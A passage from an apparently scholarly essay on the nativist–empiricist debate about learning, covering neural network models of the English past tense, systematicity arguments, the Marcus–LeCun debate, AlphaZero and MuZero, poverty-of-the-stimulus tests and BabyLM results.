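In the following years both sides looked for evidence of whether children form the past tense with one mechanism or two. In 1992 Marcus, Pinker and colleagues published a study of 11,521 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children. The median rate of errors like *goed* was only 2.5%, and the rate stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. A long period without errors usually came first, so part of the U-shape was real, but the dip was shallow, whereas regularised forms had dominated the 1986 network's answers for about twenty rounds. The errors also did not follow changes in the proportion of regular verbs. Children made fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used often, but both theories predict this, because repetition strengthens both memories and a network's weights.

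Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman improved on the earlier networks by adding a hidden layer and training with backpropagation, and they used artificial verbs so that they could control the mix of verb types. Marchman and Plunkett (1989), in *Token Frequency and Phonological Predictability in a Pattern Association Network*, studied how learning depends on how often each verb occurs and how well its sound predicts its past tense. In 1991 they reported that individual verbs could switch back and forth between correct and regularised forms, as children's verbs do, even when the vocabulary did not change. Such errors therefore did not require a sudden change in vocabulary.

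Plunkett and Marchman's 1993 network learned a vocabulary that grew gradually, and they compared its progress with that of a child named Adam. Marcus objected in 1995 that the network's U-shaped learning curve still followed an abrupt change, this time in how quickly new verbs were added. The network also turned regular verbs into irregular ones more often than the reverse, whereas children rarely say anything like *pang* for *pinged*.

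Evidence from English cannot settle whether people have a default rule, because the regular ending is also by far the most common. Marcus and colleagues turned to German in 1995. German has several plural endings. Only a small minority of nouns take *-s*, but speakers use it for names, many borrowed words and words that sound unusual. The plural of *Mann* ("man") is *Männer*, for example, but the members of a family called Mann are *die Manns*. Marcus and colleagues concluded that *-s* is the default, and that a network that extends the most common pattern could not explain this. In 1996 Ramin Nakisa and Ulrike Hahn replied with a simple network that predicted the plural type of more than 80% of nouns it had not seen. Adding a default rule made the predictions worse. Their result shows that the plurals of most German nouns can be predicted without the rule, but it doesn't explain why people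 add *-s* to surnames.

McClelland and Patterson argued that the evidence about the English regular ending favoured networks too. If the ending came from a rule that applies to every stem, it should appear suddenly in children's speech, and a verb's sound and meaning should make no difference. But children acquire the ending gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how speakers use it. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found in 2003 that people more readily add *-ed* to an invented verb when it resembles many regular ones. This counts against a single rule that applies regardless of a stem's sound, but Albright and Hayes explained it with many rules of different scope, each scored by how reliable it has been, rather than with a network.

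### What later networks changed

Most linguists thought Pinker and Prince had won the debate until Kirov and Cotterell (2018) reopened it in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, using a network designed for translation. One part reads the sounds of the stem in order, and another produces the past tense one sound at a time, using attention to look back at the stem. Because the network preserves the order of the sounds, *albal* and *albalbal* get different codes. The network received no phonetic features, so it had to learn which sounds behave alike.

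Kirov and Cotterell trained a neural network on 80% of 4,039 verbs. It learned nearly all the irregular verbs in its training set. On unseen verbs, it got about 99% of the regular ones right but only 29% of the irregular ones. All its errors on unseen irregular verbs were regularisations such as *throwed*, which a person who had never met the verb would probably say too. It produced no blends such as *ated*, though it did give *drooled* for *drawled*. During training, its output for *cling* changed from *clinged* to *clung*, back to *clinged* and then to *clung* again, although the training vocabulary stayed the same. A single network could also learn all the forms of a verb together, which partly answers the complaint that networks had to relearn the same pronunciation patterns for each ending.

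These results answer the objections about accuracy and the sound code, but they don't show whether the network is a good model of people. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) tested this in *Are we there yet?*, using the invented verbs that Albright and Hayes had given to English speakers, such as *scride*, whose past tense could be *scrided*, *scrode* or *scrid*. They trained 20 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights and in which of two similar lists of verbs they learned. All of them were nearly perfect on real verbs, but the rank correlation between their preferences and people's (1 would be perfect agreement) ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had trained a single network, and their correlations of 0.48 and 0.45 were high by comparison.

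People differ too, so each copy could be counted as one speaker, and Corkery and colleagues pooled the answers of 50 copies. Like people, the pooled networks used irregular forms more often for verbs that resembled many real irregular ones. But they were poor at predicting differences between individual verbs and fitted the human data less well than Albright and Hayes's rules. Part of the mismatch may come from the training, which rewards a single correct answer, so that most copies put over 98% of the probability on their first choice. However, children also hear only correct forms and still grow up to give varied answers.

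Later tests have had similar results. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) tested German plurals again and found that networks of this type extended the most common ending but, unlike speakers, did not use the rarer ones for unusual words. *How do we get there?* (2022) tried transformers on the English past tense and found that they did well on unseen regular verbs, but their answers for invented verbs matched people's only weakly. Networks can therefore learn inflection without built-in grammar, but the evidence that they generalise it as people do remains weak.

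Later work has avoided other objections more than it has answered them. Kirov and Cotterell's network still receives only sounds, so it cannot produce both *wrote* for *write* and *righted* for *right*. A large language model can, but only because it receives different spellings and the rest of the sentence. That is reasonable, since children hear whole sentences too, but it changes the task. The past-tense networks also received each stem paired with its past tense, whereas a child has to work out that *went* belongs with *go*. Pinker and Prince suspected that this matching explains when children's errors begin. Language models learn without such pairs, but from far more words than a child hears.

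Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate. But they noted that the central idea behind the network, that speakers learn from the statistics of what they hear, had spread through the study of language.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Pinker and Prince's case rested on evidence about one corner of English. In a later exchange, Pinker and Prince stressed that they had never said networks could not learn the past tense in principle. Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper of the same year aimed at networks in general. Their name for the link between thinking that John loves the girl and thinking the reverse was *systematicity*, and they argued that networks face a dilemma in explaining it:

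1. Suppose a network's representations have no parts that its operations can recombine. Then one could wire it to represent the first thought but not the second, so the theory does not explain why people never turn out that way.
2. Suppose they do have such parts, and the network's operations respond to how the parts are arranged. Then the network is a symbol system built out of units and weights. It tells us how the brain runs the program, but the psychological explanation is still the one that symbols give.

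Prince and Pinker (1988) put a similar choice to defenders of the past-tense network. The defenders could make testable claims about simple networks or appeal to networks powerful enough to implement any rule, but "you can't have it both ways".

Paul Smolensky looked for a way between the two options. He represented each thing and each role by a list of numbers, multiplied every number for the thing by every number for its role, and added up the results. Let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the loved one's (0, 1). With rows for the things and columns for the roles, the two thoughts are

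$$\text{John loves the girl} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{the girl loves John} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The arrangement makes a difference, although with longer lists no single unit stands for John. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a classical symbol are present whenever the symbol is, and so can affect what happens next, while Smolensky's parts exist only in the theorist's analysis. Their claim about Smolensky's parts is doubtful, because a later layer of weights can recover John from the sum and act on the result.

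The dilemma also depends on the assumption that a network that implements symbols would leave the old theory unchanged. But Pinker and Prince themselves allowed for a middle case, in which studying networks leads to symbols and operations that nobody would otherwise have proposed.

An empiricist can accept the second option, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether the mind works with symbols, while Locke asked where its ideas come from. If a network with no built-in symbols learned from examples to work like a symbol system, Fodor and Pylyshyn would be right about the adult mind, and the empiricist could still be right about how it developed.

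Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that learned systematicity is too fragile. Lake and Baroni's transformer combined words systematically after practising on suitable tasks, but the same design might not do so with other training. If all people think systematically whatever their upbringing, something more dependable than training data must be responsible. But a classical symbol system does not guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write one that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "The girl loves John". The classical theory therefore needs a further assumption about the rules the mind starts with, and the connectionist theory needs one about the experience every child gets.

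## The nativist case against deep learning, and the replies

By 2017 deep networks could label photographs and beat the best human Go players, so nativists could no longer dismiss them as trivial. They argued instead that the networks succeeded because of structure engineers had built into them, and would need much more of it to match a human mind.

### Marcus against LeCun

On 5 October 2017 Gary Marcus debated Yann LeCun, who had pioneered convolutional networks and was running AI research at Facebook. The host, NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, announced the event as *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* and compared it to the old dispute between nativists and empiricists about the brain. Marcus brought a list of ten things that he thought AI would need from the start. Marcus (2018) printed it in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*:

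- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between types and tokens (dogs in general and this dog)
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals
- a way to represent affordances, meaning what an object lets us do with it
- spatiotemporal contiguity
- causality
- translational invariance
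- a capacity for cost-benefit analysis

The philosopher David Chalmers, who moderated, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun replied that none of the ten items had to be innate. Marcus later decided that the list should also have included time and perhaps the ability to infer what others intend.

Marcus and LeCun disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Marcus wrote that much of what nativists consider innate consists of ways of learning, and that nobody knows how much of it is specific to particular domains. LeCun granted that networks need some structure. In February 2018 he discussed the question at Stanford with Christopher Manning, an expert on language processing. *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (See, 2018) reports that Manning called structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun argued that any built-in assumption is wrong for some of the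 data and may soon be obsolete. He thought that a network without such constraints would work just as well but take longer to train, and he guessed that even convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

A few weeks after the debate, LeCun also said that the current approach to machine learning was incomplete, according to Vodrahalli's (2017) lecture notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*. He wanted machines to learn without labels, by constantly predicting one part of their experience from another. Marcus has since said, in an interview published as *AI critic Gary Marcus*, that he and LeCun agree most that making networks bigger will not be enough. They still disagree about whether engineers should build in what is missing or find a way for machines to learn it.

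Marcus sums up the issue in a formula:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate formats for representing information, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and hardly any $a$, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus attributes essentially this view of the mind to Locke and thinks LeCun's view is close to it.

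The formula measures how much is innate, but the two sides dispute how domain-specific the innate part is. Marcus notes that $a$, $r$ and $k$ can each be domain-specific or domain-general. Locke's mind, with its inborn faculties, has a good deal of $a$ and no $k$. Marcus's list of ten includes both domain-general and domain-specific items. Variables, types and tokens, and cost-benefit analysis are useful in any subject, but paths and obstacles are specific to one. A moderate empiricist could therefore accept several of the items without becoming a nativist.

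### What AlphaZero was given

Marcus's main evidence was DeepMind's series of Go programs, which their designers had described as starting from a blank slate. He agreed that the programs played superbly but denied that they started from a blank slate. DeepMind's programmers had written the search procedure, which explores a branching tree of possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how each branch turns out. They had also supplied the rules and the layout of the board and chosen convolutional layers suited to Go. AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure that exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. DeepMind left this procedure out when it applied AlphaZero to chess, where pawns move in only one direction, and Marcus presumes that people made that decision too.

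Marcus compared these programs with DQN, the earlier program for Atari games, which had no built-in rules or search. He assumed that DQN could not have mastered Go and inferred that the later programs succeeded partly because of their built-in rules and search. The inference is reasonable, but he was guessing about DQN. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

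Marcus also found it ironic that DeepMind needed search trees, since nativists had long argued that children need innate machinery for handling trees to learn grammar. But a tree of chess moves and the structure of a sentence may share only their shape. Marcus also thinks that people probably learn to search through moves, so on his own account AlphaZero's tree search is a poor guide to what is innate in us.

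MuZero later matched AlphaZero without being given the rules for how a move changes the position. Marcus had predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than a program for either alone. MuZero handled both with one general algorithm. It needed extra components to learn a model of the game, but these work for any game, and they replaced rules written for a particular one. MuZero still used search and convolution, and it still had access to the real game's list of legal moves in the current position. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game.

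MuZero is a good example of what Marcus calls the reductive strategy, in which engineers start with a system that works and remove innate parts until it fails. Marcus reasonably warns that a small set of innate parts that suffices for two-player board games may not suffice for conversation. He also points out that having fewer innate parts is not always better. A young ibex on a cliff, for example, needs to walk properly from the start, because it could fall to its death while learning.

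### Start-up software and causes

Brenden Lake and three colleagues made a related case in 2017. They argued that young infants already have "start-up software", including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's goals, and that people then learn quickly because they build causal models from reusable parts. As Marcus notes, they avoided saying that the start-up software is innate, so an empiricist could suppose that infants learn it in their first months.

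Their best example was the amount of practice DQN needed. It played each Atari game for the equivalent of about 924 hours, while the professional tester had practised for about two. People can also change their aim at once, for example by trying to get the lowest score possible, but DQN would have had to train again. The gap in practice time has since narrowed a great deal. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, had a median score slightly above human level across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It had no built-in knowledge of physics or psychology, and it still did much worse than people on some of the games.

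The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a more basic objection, that learning from correlations cannot tell a system what would happen if it intervened. Suppose a barometer reads low on 20 days out of 100. There is a storm on 18 of those days and on 2 of the other 80. Then

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{18}{20} = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid \text{do(low)}) = \frac{20}{100} = 0.2$$

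The second expression is the chance of a storm if someone pushes the needle down every day. The needle does not affect the weather, so storms come as often as before. But the same hundred readings would also fit a world in which low needles cause storms, and in that world the second probability would be 0.9 too. We cannot tell which world we are in by taking more readings of the same kind.

Pearl is right about a learner that only watches, but a learner that acts can push the barometer's needle and see whether the weather changes. Game-playing programs act in this way whenever they try a move. Classical empiricists could use this reply too, since Locke held that we get our clearest idea of power from our own ability to move our bodies. A learner still needs some assumptions to draw causal conclusions from its actions, such as the assumption that pushing the needle did not change the weather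 in some other way. But these assumptions apply to medicines and billiard balls as much as to barometers, so they give little support to nativism.

### Seven arguments for innate concepts

Laurence and Margolis make the fullest nativist case in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), which is free to read. They argue that many concepts in many domains are either innate or the product of special-purpose learning mechanisms. They offer seven arguments and claim that nativism best explains all the evidence taken together. The table briefly describes each argument and what a neural network would have to do to weaken it.

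| Argument from | What it relies on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Abilities that infants show before they have had much chance to learn | A network that learns them from as little experience |
| Animals | Abilities that other species show with little experience | A network that needs no more experience than a young animal |
| Universality | Concepts that people share despite different upbringings | Networks that reach the same concepts from very different data |
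| Initial representational access | The need to represent something in a domain before learning about it | A network that starts without such representations and acquires them |
| Neural wiring | Brain regions that specialise in similar ways despite different experience | Similar specialised parts in a network that starts out uniform |
| Prepared learning | Lessons that come far more easily than others, such as fear of snakes | The same preferences in a general learner |
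| Cognitive and behavioural quirks | Oddities that a specialised mechanism would explain | The same oddities in a general learner |

Deep learning most weakens the argument from initial representational access, because networks with random starting weights regularly come to represent things they could not represent before. It does little to weaken the arguments from infants and animals. Marcus cites evidence that newborn chicks can tell the movements of living things from other movements. Even if a network learned the same distinction from a million videos, that would not explain how chicks can make it without such experience.

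In Part III of their book, Laurence and Margolis answer the main empiricist alternatives, with one chapter on neural networks, from the early models to deep learning. They hold in an earlier chapter that abstraction is compatible with both nativism and empiricism, and this matters more for Buckner. If they are right, showing that networks abstract does not by itself favour either side, since a system that evolved to handle only faces could abstract in the same way.

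Still, an argument to the best explanation depends on the alternatives. When people could build only weak general-purpose learners, nativists could often defend special mechanisms because there was no strong rival explanation. They now have to compare their theories with general-purpose learners that can learn grammar, chess and what a chair looks like, which makes their case harder to make even where their evidence hasn't changed.

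Nativists also disagree about how much innate structure the mind has. Spelke told Marcus that there are probably not many more than her six core systems, because the more systems an infant had, the more information it would need to choose among them. Steven Pinker's candidates include food, contamination, kinship, justice and a "mental Rolodex" of other people. Margolis and Laurence find six systems too confining, and argue that we should posit more innate structure whenever experience seems too poor to teach a concept.

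### A dilemma for empiricists

In *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (2023), the philosophers Majer, Childers and Hvorecký trace the empiricist programme from Skinner's behaviourism through the early neural networks to deep learning, and conclude that it has failed each time. They argue that a plain network will not match human cognition, even with more data and computing power, and that if engineers add modules to make up for its weaknesses, its success no longer supports empiricism. They recommend broadly Kantian hybrids.

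The second half of the dilemma fails against anyone who follows Locke and Hume, since neither ruled out innate faculties. A memory store or a search procedure counts against empiricism only if it starts with content or operations specific to one subject. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) makes much the same reply to those who think the biases built into language models vindicate rationalism. Whether the biases do so depends on the kind of empiricism, and the kind the paper calls "Externalized Empiricism" is compatible with such biases.

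This reply works only if empiricists say in advance what would count as evidence against their view. Otherwise they could call every module that engineers add compatible with empiricism. A reasonable test is whether a system that performs as well as people across many subjects needs parts that its designers made for just one subject, and cannot learn to do without them.

In the first half of the dilemma, Majer and colleagues made a prediction about machines, and most of the evidence against it has appeared since.

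### Necessary, or only convenient?

Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, separates two questions that Marcus and LeCun often conflated. One is whether engineers *must* give a system domain-specific features to reach human-level AI. The other is whether doing so is the most practical way to get there.

Long answers the first question with a clear no. Nativists often borrow the argument that a child's experience is too poor to teach her what she comes to know, but this doesn't apply to machines, because engineers can give them far more data than any child gets. Long also argues, roughly, that evolution started from a point where nothing had knowledge of objects, grammar or other minds, and it produced creatures that do. So human intelligence can be reached from a starting point without any domain-specific content.

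Marcus calls the claim that evolution is just slow learning one of the weakest replies he has heard. If any change over time counts as learning, he says, then so does the formation of rocks. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, he mentions someone who told him that the structure of the hand was learned. He is right that this usage would make the dispute over what is innate in people meaningless, because everything innate would count as learned. But Long's argument works whether or not evolution counts as learning, because no engineer wrote the starting knowledge, and that is enough to show that engineers need not write it.

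Nativists can also turn the comparison against empiricists. *LLM Language Learning as Evolution* proposes that training a language model is more like very fast evolution than like a child's learning. On that view, a trained model corresponds to a newborn with a rich innate endowment, and its success is little evidence of what children learn. But the human genome is far too small to hold a large model's weights. It has about three billion letters of four possible kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the total is about 750 megabytes. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 250 times as much. Evolution must pass on something far more compact, and the rest has to come from growth and experience.

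On the practical question, Long says hand-coding saves the time and data that learning would take, but requires engineers to know the right thing to code. He thinks the past decade's record favours learning, and he relies on Sutton's "bitter lesson". Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what experts know. This helped until computing became cheap enough for general methods to overtake the hand-built systems.

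Sutton's two general methods are learning and search. Marcus cites tree search as innate structure that made AlphaZero possible, while Sutton would cite AlphaZero as a success for general methods. Both descriptions are accurate, because the search was built in and is useful in many domains. The bitter lesson is therefore an argument against hand-coding knowledge of particular subjects, and a much weaker argument against building in general machinery.

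It also leaves open whether a rich innate endowment is useful to an animal. Grimmer tries to test this without taking sides. He models evolution with a meta-learning procedure that selects starting points from which an individual can learn fast, on the assumption that slow learners are more likely to die in childhood. The simulated evolution determines how much is innate, so nobody has to write any of it by hand.

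### One learning rule for many tasks

In a June 2026 paper, Rothschild asks what would follow for human learning if today's AI turned out to be a good model of it. His answer concerns associationism, the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Associationists usually hold that the same one or two mechanisms do this in every domain, and that these mechanisms work gradually, by correcting errors.

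The best-known associationist theory of this kind is the one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

$V_i$ is the strength with which one signal, such as a bell, predicts food. The sum covers all the signals present, $\lambda$ is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a dog already expects food at the sound of a bell, so the bell's strength is 1, and a light now comes on with the bell. Food arrives as expected, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the dog learns nothing about the light. Leon Kamin had found this effect in rats in the 1960s. As Rescorla noted, the rule is nearly the same as the one for correcting the weights of a single unit in a network.

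Rothschild argues that deep learning has extended this idea to tasks that look nothing like conditioning, because researchers found ways to turn them into problems with a correct answer to learn from. For an image generator, the answer is the noise that researchers added to a picture. Chess is harder, because a player finds out only at the end whether the moves were good. The solution, as in DQN, is to train the program's earlier estimates of its prospects to match its later ones.

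Sutton objects that this kind of learning does not happen in nature, since "Squirrels don't go to school". Rothschild replies that brains may make their own targets, as these programs do. An animal can correct its expectations using what it sees next, and dopamine signals in mammals' brains closely follow the errors that a chess program of this kind would compute. This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of showing that brains train themselves as networks do.

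If he is right, this mainly undermines an old argument that learning cannot explain where new concepts come from. In Fodor's version, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and testing it, but nobody can form the hypothesis without already having the concept. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it adjusts weights without stating any hypothesis. A follower of Fodor might answer that the network's design fixed in advance everything it could ever represent. But a programming language fixes every possible program in the same sense, and someone still has to write those programs. Deep learning's clearest victory is over Fodor's position, which leading nativists had given up. Laurence and Margolis devote the last part of their book to arguing against him, and Rule and Piantadosi (2025) also reject his conclusion in *The end of radical concept nativism*.

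Rothschild draws only limited further conclusions from the result. A network's design matters as well as its learning rule, and neither convolution nor attention has a counterpart in classical associationism. Once trained, a language model that works through a problem step by step is doing something more like reasoning than conditioning. Most importantly, a learning rule that people use for every subject could work alongside innate biases about number, space and other agents. The evidence for such biases comes from infants, and success in AI does not undermine it.

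Rothschild mentions a proposal that would suit empiricists. In 2020, Cecilia Heyes and colleagues suggested that evolution has adapted the outer parts of the mind, such as those that govern what we notice and want, to particular subjects, but has left the central mechanisms of learning general. A newborn's tendency to look at faces would fit this proposal well, but an innate concept of number would not.

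### How the predictions have fared

In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks could not explain structured thought or learning from a single example. He was wrong about what networks can do. Networks now solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, and a language model can use an invented word correctly after reading one sentence that defines it.

Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2018 he thought it likely that understanding language would require innate operations on syntactic trees, that three-dimensional scenes would require geometric primitives, and that games of alliance would require a theory of mind. Transformers translate, summarise and converse fluently without built-in syntax trees. He also complained that AlphaZero could not report whether a position was symmetrical or play to lose. General-purpose models can discuss such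 questions about games whose rules they have just read.

Marcus was right, however, that combining learning with symbolic methods would be useful, and he had praised AlphaZero as such a hybrid. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players who entered more than one game in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning module that predicted what the other players would do. Current agents that run code and use other software are hybrids too. But a tool for running code can be used in any subject, so its usefulness is not evidence for nativism.

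The strong nativist predictions about what machines need have mostly failed. Very few of the items on Marcus's list had to be built into the systems that now do what he doubted they could. The nativist claims about children are much stronger, because those systems had far more to learn from than children do.

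## What can be learned from as much experience as a child has

Researchers can remove the networks' advantage in experience by training them on about as much as a child has. Nativists' best-known argument about language, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, holds that learners know more than their experience could have taught them, so something must be innate. This argument would fail if a general-purpose network learned what children learn from a similar amount of experience.

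### Two rules for asking a question

To turn "The man is happy" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary verb "is" to the front and say "Is the man happy?" A child who hears many such sentences could explain them by either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause.

The rules give different results when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the "is" of the main clause gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" Linguists call the first-auxiliary rule linear, because it depends only on the order of the words, and the main-clause rule hierarchical, because it depends on how the words group into clauses.

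Children hear few sentences that could tell them which rule is right. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yet Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had found in 1987 that children from about four and a half consistently follow the hierarchical rule. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* sets out the nativist reasoning roughly as follows:

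1. A child has to pick the right rule from many possible ones.
2. What she hears is limited and messy, and leaves most of the wrong rules standing.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a purely general learning procedure could do this from the same input.
5. So children must have innate biases specific to language.

Empiricists mostly dispute the fourth step. A child who rarely hears the decisive questions still hears thousands of sentences in which a phrase like "the man who is tall" behaves as a unit. A general learner might infer from this indirect evidence that English rules apply to such units.

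### What would count as a proof

Large language models handle these questions well. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test in *A Unified Assessment*, which covers this construction and three others. But Gabe Dupre, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026), cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, while recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need about a million years to hear ten trillion tokens. The nativist argument is about what a child can learn from what she hears, so success with so much more data doesn't refute it.

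In 2022, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman set out the conditions under which a model's success would be evidence about how children learn language. As Dupre describes these conditions, the model must master the construction without the data that nativists say a learner would need. It must have no other advantage that makes up for the missing data, such as a vastly larger training set. And it must not start with a language-specific bias towards the right answer. A model that met these conditions would prove only that the construction *can* be learned. A failure would prove even less, because the model might lack some general ability that children have.

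Researchers test this with *ablation* experiments. They delete the supposedly necessary sentences from the training data, train a model on the rest, and check whether it learns the construction anyway. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective normally follows the number. They trained models on a corpus of the size a child might hear, with every such phrase removed. The models still learned the construction better than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further deletions suggested that the models were generalising from more common phrases like "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural.

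This result shows that the absence of examples is a poor reason to call something unlearnable, because related phrases may contain the evidence. It doesn't refute any actual nativist theory, since nobody thinks that children are born knowing about phrases like "a beautiful five days".

*A Unified Assessment* applied the same method to four constructions that nativists do cite. These were questions, forbidden gaps (as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"), the choice between "himself" and "herself", and the contraction "wanna". (English speakers shorten "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?", but not in "Who do you want to laugh?") Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for transformers trained on a mixture of speech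 and simple writing. By the paper's estimate, a child hears between 10 and 50 million words in the years when she acquires these constructions.

| Construction | 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 50 million words, direct evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Forbidden gaps | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
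| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

Direct evidence made no consistent difference, which suggests that whatever the models learned came from elsewhere in the text. The high score for "wanna" is weak evidence of learning, because a crude model that only tracks runs of five words scored 75% on it. The results for "himself" and "herself" are stronger evidence, since the crude model scored 43% there and the transformer improved with more data. On questions, the transformers stayed close to guessing however much training data they had.

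The researchers then tested whether three biases would help the models. They trained some models on nested brackets first, steered the attention of others towards words that are close in the sentence's grammatical structure, and gave others a short memory that gradually lengthened. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four constructions.

The way a network is trained may matter as much as its data. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on about 10 million words from recordings of parents and children. When the networks had to turn statements into questions, a transformer followed the hierarchical rule in 26% of the cases where it conflicts with the linear rule, and an older type of network did so in 15%. But Kabir Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with a different objective learned the hierarchical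 rule from data that had taught earlier networks the linear one. That data consisted of artificial sentences, so nobody yet knows whether the same change would work on what children hear.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has invited researchers to build the best language model they can from no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent round with published results. The organisers tested entries on grammar, world knowledge and understanding of texts. They separately scored how closely the models matched people's reading times, the order in which children learn words, and the endings people give to invented words. They also trained baseline models, mostly versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design.

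| Word limit | Winner, language tasks | Best baseline, language tasks | Winner, likeness to people | Best baseline, likeness to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |

Among models trained on 100 million words, no winner matched the previous year's design. The best entry on language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden words. The 10-million-word winner also learned by filling in hidden words, with harder words hidden more often. Many entrants tried ordering the data from simple to complex, roughly as a child experiences language, but changing the network or its training objective worked better.

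These averages are hard to interpret. Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, the paper on that 10-million-word winner, admit that a model they had trained with a mistake scored higher overall than any of their others. Scores on BLiMP, which tests only grammar, are easier to compare with human performance. It has 67,000 pairs of sentences, and individual people agree with its answers close to 90% of the time. GPT-BERT reached 86% after training on 100 million words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Edman and Fraser's winner reached 71% on 10 million.

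The 2026 round kept both limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, report that their model was leading this track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. This is sensible engineering, but it breaks Warstadt and Bowman's conditions, because the large language model had learned from far more language than any child hears.

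Even ordinary entries have advantages over children. The rules of the 2025 round let a model go over its data about ten times, so a model trained on 100 million words could process a billion. The organisers had earlier defended repetition by pointing out that people can return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has shown that children replay what they hear in this way. They also found no agreement about what a realistic training set would contain. Only about a tenth of the words in the 2024 winner's training data came from speech to children.

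Small models trained on 4.3 million words of such speech did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the models do not learn as children do, since realistic data should help if they did. *A Unified Assessment* did find an advantage for its more child-like mixture, which averaged 66.9% against 61.9% for Wikipedia at 50 million words. But all of that advantage comes from "wanna", which hardly ever occurs in an encyclopedia.

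The two papers also judge the overall evidence differently. *A Unified Assessment* takes scores above chance as a challenge to the idea that these rules can be acquired only through innate syntax. Bazin and colleagues require something close to human performance and conclude that language models have neither refuted nor confirmed the nativist argument. A proof of learnability should meet the stricter standard, since children do much better than 54% on questions. Still, scores above chance show that the input contains more evidence than some nativists assumed.

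### Through a child's eyes

Children also see what people are talking about. This may help them, but a room contains many things that a new word could refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from such experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking life over that time.

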